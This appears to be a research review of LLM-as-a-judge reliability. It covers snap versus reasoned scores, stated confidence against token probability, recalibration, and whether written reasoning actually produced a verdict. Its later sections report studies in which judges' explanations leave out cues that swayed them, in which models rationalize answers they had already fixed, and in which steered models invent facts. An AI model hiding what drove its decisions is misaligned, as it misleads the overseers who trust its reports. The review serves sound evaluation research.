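
In 30 of 40 comparisons of scoring methods that used the mean, the judge was more accurate without reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the sharper distributions that reasoning produces. So a judge's reasoned score can be worse than its snap score even when the rationale is sensible, because the sharper distribution loses the fine gradations that made the mean useful.

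The result reversed when small judges had to rank two responses directly. Without reasoning, the accuracy of Prometheus-2, one of the three open judges, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. By the earlier formula for accuracy differences, its two sets of verdicts must have differed on at least 42% of the pairs. Its snap scores would be a poor reason to overrule its reasoned verdicts. Part of the fall may have occurred because Prometheus-2 was trained to write feedback before its verdict, so giving an immediate verdict was an unfamiliar task.

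These judges date from 2024, and Wang and colleagues used one prompt per setting. Newer models trained specifically for reasoning often gain more from it. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen3 judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate on RewardBench with thinking than without. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation made most judges less consistent, although a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved on difficult comparisons. These results help answer whether a judge should reason at all, but they don't show whether the mean of a newer judge's snap distribution would still beat the mean of its reasoned one, so the 30-in-40 result is best treated as a finding about judges of that generation.

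### Alternatives that the verdict token does not show

After reasoning, the chosen verdict has nearly all the probability, so an evaluator might look at the second most probable verdict to see what else the judge considered. Xu did this in the token test described earlier. The judge reads a claim and some evidence, then answers SUPPORTS, REFUTES, CONFLICTING or INSUFFICIENT. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels this claim CONFLICTING, but a panel of three judges answered REFUTES.

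In the run with token probabilities, gpt-oss-120b chose SUPPORTS or REFUTES on 57 claims that the dataset labels CONFLICTING. On all 57, CONFLICTING was not among the 20 most likely tokens at the start of the verdict, because the judge's reasoning had already reached one of the other two verdicts.

Xu had first tried asking for a single letter, so that the verdict would come at the start of the reply. That didn't produce useful alternatives either. The most probable alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and text fragments, and the other three verdict letters each had a probability below one in ten billion. So written reasoning is not the only possible source of extreme probabilities, and an evaluator should check that a judge's snap scores vary before relying on their margins.

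Asking again in a fresh conversation worked better. Xu gave four judges the same claims and evidence, without their earlier answers or any mention of verdicts, and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. Judges had to quote a passage for each side they reported. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides in 29 of the 44 claims with conflicting evidence that it had earlier forced into one direction (66%), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45 (62%). The same two models reported both sides for only 7.5% and 11.6% of the claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever the question suggested.

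The other two judges, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, failed a check that Xu had set in advance. The new question had to detect the conflict in at least 70% of the cases that the judge itself had labelled CONFLICTING, but it did so in only 56% and 54%, respectively. The token test and the successful fresh queries therefore come from different models. Another experiment partly fills this gap. In it, Xu had each judge list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. gpt-oss-120b still gave a one-sided verdict on 58 conflicting claims, and it had listed opposing evidence for 27 of them.

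A fresh question draws the model's attention to the conflict, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model considered the conflict when it wrote its original verdict. The labels are also uncertain. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims and did not agree on any as a case where the conflict should stand. Still, the experiment shows that a judge can find strong grounds for a different verdict even when its token probabilities suggest there was no alternative.

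### Clamping the probability or sampling more rationales

Researchers at Anthropic met this problem when they trained an assistant to be harmless using another model's judgments in place of human ones, as described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). This feedback model read two responses and a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. The researchers used its probabilities for the letters A and B as training targets for a preference model, which learns to give better responses higher scores. When the feedback model didn't write out its reasoning, the probabilities worked much better as targets than zeros and ones, which the researchers attributed to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

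When the feedback model reasoned first, its text usually stated which option was better, and the probabilities that followed were close to 0% or 100% and poorly calibrated. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and clamping to 40–60% helped more, so they adopted the narrower range. This changed a probability of 99% to 60%, and 1% to 40%.

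Such a severe limit might help because of how preference models usually turn scores into probabilities. They apply the logistic function to the gap between two scores, so a target probability p requires a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). That is about 4.60 for a target of 0.99, 1.39 for 0.80 and 0.41 for 0.60. Large gaps give the assistant a strong incentive to exaggerate whatever the feedback model preferred, and in the experiments without clamping it did learn to give more extreme responses.

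Clamping reduces the harm from overconfident labels but can't restore the missing information. If nearly every probability starts close to 0 or 1, nearly every label ends up at 0.40 or 0.60, whether the judge would have reached that verdict in 95% of its rationales or in 55%. An evaluator therefore shouldn't compare a clamped 0.60 for B with a snap score of 0.70 for A, since the developer chose the 0.60. The evidence for clamping is fairly informal. The researchers described the improvement qualitatively, and they used a different feedback model when they asked for reasoning, so reasoning may not account for all the change in calibration.

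*Constitutional AI* notes that recovering graded labels would have required several rationales per label. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tried this on pairs of summaries by averaging the judge's probabilities over 16 sampled rationales, which estimates the sum over possible rationales. With one greedy rationale, the judge agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time. With 16 rationales, agreement fell to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and to 72.8% at a temperature of 1.0.

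Using four rationales instead of 16 changed the results by no more than 0.4 points. The researchers suggest that random sampling may have produced worse rationales than greedy decoding. If so, a better estimate of what a judge tends to conclude at a high temperature can still predict the right answer less well, so an evaluator should test the temperature as well as the number of runs.

In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) got better results by counting verdicts. They treat a thinking judge's verdict as nearly certain once the judge has written its reasoning, so they ignore the probability attached to each verdict and count how many runs favored each response or ended in a tie. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash support this choice. With 12 runs per item, weighting each vote by the probability of the text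 behind it beat a plain majority vote on only one of eight tasks, where it reduced the average error from 0.527 to 0.524.

A plain majority vote treats a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split as the same result. Dadkhahi and colleagues keep the difference by computing a margin from the votes for each response, c₊ and c₋:

s = ½ ln[(c₊ + 1) / (c₋ + 1)]

The margin is 0.09 for a 5–4 split and 1.15 for a 9–0 split. A small statistical model combines this margin with the number of ties and picks the verdict with the lowest expected error, where choosing the wrong winner counts twice as much as wrongly calling a tie. On the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, the method's average error with 12 runs was 0.285, compared with 0.384 for majority voting. Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted the method to a small set of labelled examples, an advantage that majority voting did not have.

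## Stated confidence and token probability as measures of reliability

Sampling a dozen rationales for every case takes a lot of compute, so evaluators would like a single, easily obtained number that separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Two candidates are the snap score and the judge's stated confidence, which takes only a few extra tokens to generate. In the opening example, the judge gave A a snap score of 0.70, then wrote that it was 80% confident in B. The evaluator can't use these two numbers to choose between A and B without knowing how well each kind of number predicts whether a verdict is correct.

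### Why studies of the two signals conflict

The early comparisons used models that answered questions, not judges. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer, then took the probability it gave to the token "True" as its verdict on that answer. This is close to the p(YES) of a judge that marks answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), by Katherine Tian and colleagues, found stated confidence better calibrated than sampling frequency, which is how often the model gave an answer in ten runs. Tian's team used sampling frequency because they had no access to token probabilities, so their result is weak evidence about a token probability like Kadavath's.

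Later work did not settle the matter. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites Ni and colleagues (2024), who found that token probability worked better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024), who found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families. They also note that training a base model to be an assistant harms its calibration, even when it raises accuracy.

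Kim and Kang found that one reason for the conflict is that the probability of an answer depends on the text before it, and researchers have used different text. They measured the effect with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of short questions, for a total of 20 settings. Each model gave its best guess and stated the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the label (right or wrong) fixed while they fed each answer back to the model after different introductory text. Each time, they took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities so that long answers did not automatically score lower.

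| Signal | Text before the answer | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability | The question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token probability | The prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | The prompt that produced the answer | 0.702 | 0.433 |

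Whether stated confidence or token probability ranks answers better can depend on the prompt used to read the token probability. On the same answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, while token probability had 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 under the original prompt. Token probability ranked answers better under the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 settings. In eight of them, the change of prompt reversed which measure was better, counting only reversals larger than sampling error. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same shift. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, rescaling the probabilities could not have produced the shift.

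An even larger change does not show up in the ECE column. After the bare question, the token probability averaged 0.149 and was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. Under the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. ECE stayed about the same because the underconfidence and the overconfidence happened to be about equally large on average. Which prompt gives the better-calibrated token probability therefore depends on how hard the questions are. The original prompt did so in eight of the ten settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of the settings where accuracy was lower.

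Most of the gain in ranking came from telling the model to give only a short guess, which raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability left the ranking almost unchanged. Kim and Kang don't single out a mechanism, but the compliance problem described earlier may explain the gain. Without the instruction, a model may be about to write a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer partly measures whether the model would reply in that form.

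These were question-answering tasks with no reasoning before the answer, not judging tasks. The effect was much smaller in the version closest to a judge's verdict, where the models chose among lettered options. The ECE comparison moved by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, though by much more for Qwen3.5-9B, and the signal with the higher AUROC never changed. But both prompts in that version already asked for a letter. The choice of context probably matters less for an evaluator with a clear verdict prompt and a high compliance rate, but the evaluator should still read the snap score under the exact prompt the judge will use.

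A side experiment in the same work is closer to judging because the models rated answers they had not written. Their stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for the dataset's reference answer than for another model's plausible wrong answer, and in 22% of these pairs it was higher for the wrong answer. Wording had a larger effect than correctness. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, switching from one correct form to another changed stated confidence by 0.114. A judge's stated confidence may therefore depend on how familiar an answer looks, although these models had no chance to check the answers before rating them.

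The relative calibration of stated confidence and token probability can also depend on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages and English. In the African languages, token probability was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.429 compared with 0.561 for stated confidence. In English the two were about equal. A signal chosen using English data may therefore be the wrong one for judging text in other languages.

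### Evidence from judge models

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) has the most direct comparison for judges. On 490 pairs of responses, Landesberg asked a judge to output just A or B and computed A's share of the probability, which is a snap score. In a separate prompt, Landesberg asked for the probability that A was better. Landesberg then sorted each set of probabilities into five bins and checked how often A had won in each bin.

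| Bin | Mean snap score for A | A won | Mean stated probability for A | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Snap scores differed from the outcome by an average of 0.27, and stated probabilities by 0.12. These averages count every bin equally. Most snap scores fell in the two outer bins, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting the bins by size would probably have increased the average gap for snap scores.

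The table measures calibration, but it also suggests that stated probabilities rank pairs better than snap scores do. Between the lowest bin and the highest, A's win rate rose by 64 percentage points for stated probabilities and by only 30 for snap scores. The fourth row is relevant to the opening example, because it shows that when this judge gave A a snap score of about 0.70, A won 36% of the time. Few pairs fell in that bin, so the 36% is rough, but it shows that an unchecked snap score of 0.70 may mean little. Landesberg's explanation is that a judge told to output a single letter is very sure of its choice even when wrong, whereas asking for a probability forces it to consider its uncertainty. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the snap scores and stated probabilities came from different prompts.

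Stated confidence can be badly inflated too. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench. Each judge had to give its choice, then a confidence from 0 to 100, then an explanation, so models without built-in reasoning stated their confidence before explaining anything. GPT-4o was right on about half the pairs and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39, which implies an average stated confidence of about 89% if it was overconfident at every level. Llama-3.3-70B stated a confidence in the top or bottom tenth of the scale on 43% of the pairs and was right on only 54% of those.

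Tian and colleagues also computed confidence for eight of these judges from the token probabilities of their choices. Stated confidence had the lower ECE for six of them, including GPT-4o, whose ECE was 0.45 with token probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the exceptions, with an ECE of 0.12 for stated confidence and 0.07 for token probability. It reasons before it answers and was right on more than three-quarters of the pairs, so its high token probabilities overstated its accuracy by less.

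Their third method ran each judge ten times and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as its confidence. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than this repeated sampling for nine of the 14 judges. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64% of the pairs under both methods, but its ECE was 0.18 for stated confidence and 0.35 for sampling, probably because its runs nearly always agreed, even on its mistakes. Agreement between runs is informative only if a judge's errors vary from run to run. Sampling did better for DeepSeek-R1 and for two smaller models distilled from it.

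The size of these errors calls for caution. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20% and GPT-4.1-nano's was 27%, although guessing between two responses should give about 50%. Tian and colleagues do not explain why. Token confidence in a two-way choice is always at least 50%, so accuracies this low guarantee a large ECE however uncertain the judge was. Comparing signals for the same judge is more informative than looking at the absolute figures.

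### Probes on the judge's internal activations

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) added a signal from the judge's internal activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a prediction, in this case the probability that the verdict is correct. The researchers let each judge reason, express its uncertainty and give a verdict, then applied the probe to the activations at the last token. They chose the probe's weights to minimize the Brier score on labelled comparisons from a separate dataset.

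The results for six of their eight judges, those with a conventional dense architecture, depended heavily on the benchmark:

| Signal | ECE on JudgeBench | ECE on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.107 to 0.263 | 0.007 to 0.078 |
| Majority share of ten runs | 0.105 to 0.259 | 0.031 to 0.249 |
| Linear probe | 0.048 to 0.135 | 0.067 to 0.190 |

The probe had a lower ECE than stated confidence for all six judges on JudgeBench, but a higher one for all six on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to RewardBench being easier. A judge that always claims 95% confidence looks well calibrated where it is right 95% of the time and badly overconfident where it is right 60%. The probes gave lower confidence figures, which were closer to the judges' accuracy on the difficult pairs but too low on the easy ones.

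AUROC removes this advantage because it ignores the general level of confidence. On JudgeBench, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the judge's maximum token probability for all seven judges in that comparison. Stated confidence scored 0.692 and token probability 0.515 for Qwen 32B, and the scores were 0.645 and 0.435 for GPT-OSS 20B. For Llama 8B, both were 0.468, slightly worse than chance. These judges reasoned before giving their verdicts, so the comparison did not test the snap score. Even the better signal is a modest guide, since with an AUROC of 0.692, a wrong verdict gets higher confidence than a right one about three times in ten.

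The probe's AUROC was within 2.5 points of stated confidence for six of the seven judges, so on JudgeBench it mostly improved the scale of the confidence figures and barely improved their ranking. The probe also learned from labelled verdicts, whereas the comparison used the judges' stated figures uncorrected. Some of the probe's advantage might disappear if an evaluator used the same labels to correct the stated figures. Probes require access to a model's activations, which rules out hosted judges. Gulati and Wunder trained a related probe to choose which answers people should review.

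How well any of these signals indicates reliability depends on the kind of judgment. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), the probability the judge Jev assigned to its verdict had an AUROC of 0.839 and 0.740 on two binary verification tests, 0.682 on pairwise comparison, and only 0.599 and 0.550 on graded ratings. An evaluator should therefore trust the margin of a snap score less on a rating scale than on a yes-or-no question.

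On this evidence, stated confidence is usually the better measure of a judge's reliability to try first, if the evaluator asks for a probability and checks it on labelled cases. The evidence against the snap score is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because only Landesberg's comparison tests a judge that clearly had no chance to reason.

### Recalibrating a score

If a judge's figures are too high but in a sensible order, an evaluator can correct them with labelled cases. The two standard methods first convert a probability p to log-odds, logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)], and convert back at the end with the logistic function σ. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number:

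new p = σ(logit(p) / T)

A T above 1 pulls every figure towards 0.50. Despite the name, this has no effect on how the judge samples its text. Platt scaling uses two numbers:

new p = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

In both cases, software picks the numbers that make the labels most probable. Suppose a judge gives 300 labelled verdicts, 100 at each of three confidence levels, and the best temperature turns out to be 2.8:

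| Original confidence | Right out of 100 | Log-odds | Log-odds / 2.8 | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 80 | 3.89 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 69 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 57 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The ECE falls from 0.17 to less than 0.01, at least on the cases used for fitting, but the AUROC stays at 0.62. A verdict at 0.98 still ranks above one at 0.90, and the 20 wrong verdicts at the top still have the same confidence as the 80 right ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no strictly increasing formula can change the AUROC, because AUROC compares pairs of scores and such a formula never changes which score in a pair is higher. Recalibration therefore will not help an evaluator whose complaint is that the judge is as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones.

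Rescaling can't correct a reversed order either, unless the formula reverses the scores. Qi and colleagues found that three Qwen3.5 judges tended to give higher token probabilities to their wrong verdicts than to their correct ones. Temperature scaling would preserve that order. Platt scaling with a negative *a* would reverse it, but the evaluator would be relying on the judge to keep giving higher probabilities to its wrong verdicts. Afrin and Shihab excluded negative values of *a* in their tests.

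The extra number in Platt scaling, b, matters when a judge systematically favors the first response. Temperature scaling can't correct this bias because it leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged. Suppose labelled pairs give a = 1 and b = −1 for such a judge. Its snap score of 0.70 for the first response becomes σ(0.85 − 1) = 0.46, so the snap verdict switches to the second response. If the reasoned verdict was already for the second response, the two no longer conflict. The ranking of pairs by the first response's score stays the same. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports a similar problem in pooling the verdicts of several judges. Temperature scaling could not correct the asymmetric errors, and Platt scaling was the most robust default.

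More flexible methods need more labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes isotonic regression, which replaces the formula with a rising series of steps, so it can correct irregular errors. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values. Stated confidence is often like this because judges tend to repeat round numbers. Isotonic regression can also merge neighboring scores into ties, which changes the AUROC.

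### Where the labels should come from

A correction fitted on labelled cases works less well when the cases that follow differ from them. Afrin and Shihab had eight small open judges state the probability that an answer was correct on eight tasks, including mathematics, summarization and code. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the task being judged reduced the mean ECE from 0.393 to 0.254, while the AUROC stayed at 0.611. Platt scaling fitted on a different task made the Brier score worse than no correction in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for the 16-label method. An ECE of 0.254 is still large, and with 40 items per task the individual results are noisy.

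Corrections fitted on another task looked even less suitable for stronger judges. For four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted this way did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while fitting it on 16 labels from the target task lowered the score by the same amount.

Afrin and Shihab also show why unlabelled cases from the new task can't replace labels. If a judge gave every answer on that task the same score, the scores would look identical whether 25% or 75% of the answers were right. Any corrected figure the evaluator chose would be off by at least 25 points in one of those two situations.

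Changing the prompt can also make a correction less accurate. Kim and Kang fitted a correction for token probabilities in one context and applied it in another. In all 20 settings, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted in the context where it was applied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a related problem with reward models, which score responses during training. The same score can mean one level of quality for a coding question and another for creative writing, so a single formula may be inaccurate for both.

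After recalibrating a judge, an evaluator should choose the cutoff for accepting answers again on the new scale. Afrin and Shihab simulated a system that accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.50 and otherwise abstains, which carries a fixed penalty. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below the cutoff, so the system accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and its expected penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

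Even a well-calibrated snap score does not give the probability that the snap verdict is right when the reasoning contradicts it. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts a snap score of 0.70, and 70 of them are right. Its reasoning agrees with 80 of the verdicts, of which 64 are right, and contradicts the other 20, of which 6 are right. The score is perfectly calibrated over all 100 verdicts, but the snap verdict is right in only 30% of the conflicts. To recalibrate the score for conflicts, the evaluator has to fit the correction on labelled conflicts.

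## Whether the written reasoning produced the verdict

An evaluator with too few labelled conflicts to fit such a correction can still read the rationale. In the opening example, the judge gave A a snap score of 0.70 and then wrote a paragraph arguing for B. If the paragraph points out a mistake in A that the evaluator can confirm, it hardly matters how the judge came to write the paragraph. But few evaluators check every rationale by hand. Most trust that the judge reached its verdict by comparing the responses in its text.

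Trust in the written reasoning can be misplaced in two ways. The judge may justify a verdict that something else had already determined, which researchers call post-hoc rationalization. Or an irrelevant cue may change the verdict without appearing in the reasoning. For example, a note that an expert wrote response B could tip the judge towards B, while the judge credits B's clarity in its rationale. A judge can rationalize without omitting anything important, as when it favors the better response at once and then lists that response's real merits. A judge that only defends its snap verdict will never contradict it, but an unmentioned cue can easily make the two verdicts conflict.

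This evidence comes from research on models that answer questions. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that biased prompts changed models' answers while their explanations left out the bias. In one such prompt, the answer to every worked example was (A). *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) found that models often gave the same answer even when their reasoning was cut short or had mistakes added to it. Chen et al. (2025) gave hints to models trained specifically for reasoning, and *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that those models mentioned the hints they had demonstrably used only 25% to 39% of the time.

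### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model's final answer becomes predictable. They studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, made the model answer immediately, and asked another language model whether the text so far indicated a final answer.

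On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the outside reader could find an answer in the text. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose as the text continued. A difference near zero means the two rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on GPQA-Diamond's hard questions the answer became predictable only as the model worked it out in writing. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

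In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered less than half as often per step in these responses as in the rest. A visible change of mind is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, although its timing did not reliably match shifts in the probe's confidence.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, took a reading before any reasoning at all. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four tasks with two possible answers. At the last token of the prompt, a linear probe predicted the answer that the model would give after reasoning:

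| Task | Probe's AUROC across models | Change in accuracy from reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Judging social behavior | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where some models gained most from reasoning. But on the sports task, answers were fairly predictable in advance and still improved with reasoning. Even with an AUROC of 0.9, the text could still change a good number of answers.

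To test whether the probe's direction influences the answer as well as predicting it, Cox and colleagues added that direction to the activations while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. Some models then invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, while others stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow. But the researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from biasing the answer letter directly. The method had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

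*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for two reasoning models deciding whether to call a software tool. A probe applied before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, steering flipped 11% to 79% of decisions. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, it normally replied that it had no tool for this. Under steering, it instead argued for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. Calling a tool is a different task from judging, but both involve a choice between a few options followed by a written justification.

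A probe can also succeed just because the model is about to name an option, since its activations must then contain whatever it needs to write that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished this from a settled answer by training two probes at the same position, right before the model first named a wrong option. One predicted the option about to appear and the other predicted the final answer. On puzzles with several candidate answers, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time for Qwen3.5-4B, against 23.4% by chance. The second was right only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance.

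Han and colleagues then found a counterexample to their own result. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8 points, while the next-mention probe beat its own by only 23.0. The final-answer probe was well above baseline even before the text had mentioned any option. The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, so the researchers can't say which difference reversed the result. Their causal tests were also inconclusive. Steering failed a check they had set in advance, and swapping activations usually changed which option the model named next but almost never its final answer.

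On easy questions, then, the final answer can often be predicted before the model reasons, but this doesn't establish when the answer becomes fixed. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found a related gap across 41 open judges, where editing activations could change the verdict at earlier layers than those where a probe could first read it. Similarly, a snap score may reflect an initial verdict that can still change.

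### Cues that judges leave out

A judge model's verdict can depend on a cue that its explanation leaves out. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false dates to pairs of answers and then swapped the dates. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. Its explanations never mentioned the dates.

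Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label. Both studies covered short stories as well as factual answers. A few of the later study's results show how loosely influence and mention are connected:

| Judge | Material | False label | Net shift in verdicts, in points | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
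| GPT-4o | Factual answers | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Author's education | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Author's ethnicity | 3 | 46% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B were about equally sensitive to dates, but only Qwen3-235B mentioned them. Qwen3-235B also often mentioned ethnicity labels that barely affected its verdicts. An evaluator therefore can't measure a cue's influence by searching rationales for it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly notes that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. Automatic searches also make mistakes. When gpt-oss-20b searched for reasoning that credited a hint with influencing the answer, human annotators agreed with only 36% of the cases it flagged.

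In both of these studies of labels, the judge had to give its verdict before its reason, so the reason could not have produced the verdict. The results show that explanations written after the verdict are a poor record of what influenced the judge, but they don't show how often a judge that reasons first would leave out the same cue.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether the order matters. They call a judge cue-invariant if changing an irrelevant cue C doesn't affect its ranking r while the texts X stay the same:

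Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

Five open judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of one document. In most tests, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older summarization method. One prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. Another, called Proof-Before-Preference, required the judge to write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, score the summaries from those notes alone, and then give its verdict.

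The researchers showed each judge the wrong labels, recorded its verdict and then revealed the right ones. Judges prompted to give the verdict first changed it on 76% to 85% of pairs, compared with 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. A third prompt listed four criteria but still put the verdict before the explanation. It did little better than the first prompt, with judges changing their verdicts on 76% to 82% of pairs.

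Part of the improvement over the first prompt may come from ties. Without labels, judges using Proof-Before-Preference called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie, which is reasonable for two paraphrases, while judges using the first prompt almost never did. A judge that nearly always calls a tie has few preferences to reverse. But ties probably don't explain all of the improvement, because judges using the criteria prompt called about 71% to 84% of pairs a tie without labels and still changed most of their verdicts when the researchers corrected the labels. The study covers only summarization and reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict stayed the same. Under their formula, the two explanations would need a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for texts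 defending the same verdict on the same summaries. The change in verdicts is the more useful result, and it gives evaluators of small judges some reason to ask for the evidence first.

### The argument from disagreement

Research on rationalization seems to give a reason to follow the reasoned verdict when it conflicts with the snap score. If the written reasoning only justified a verdict the judge model already favored, it would end on the snap verdict. In a conflict, it ends on a different one, so conflicts would be the cases in which the reasoning affected the verdict.

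For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers flipped, so most answers didn't depend on the text. When the researchers instead inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the other answer, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task flipped for every model, so text can evidently overturn an answer that the model would have given without it.

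Jo describes what may be a natural case of this. The model was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away, and the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and nine of those 10 had its thinking mode on. Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to examine six of the runs that ended in "drive". In five of them, its reading of the activations just before the recommendation was "walk". The reasoning seems to have sometimes overturned a wrong first inclination at a late stage, though the evidence is a single question and a handful of runs.

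One weakness in the argument is that the snap score and the reasoned verdict often come from different prompts. A judge might favor A when the prompt asks for a single letter and B when the prompt asks for an explanation, even before it has written any explanation. The reasoning could then merely rationalize B, and the verdict would still contradict the snap score. An evaluator can test for this by using the reasoning prompt with an ellipsis in place of the rationale, then comparing the probabilities of A and B. If B is already more likely, the prompt changed the verdict and the reasoning may have added nothing.

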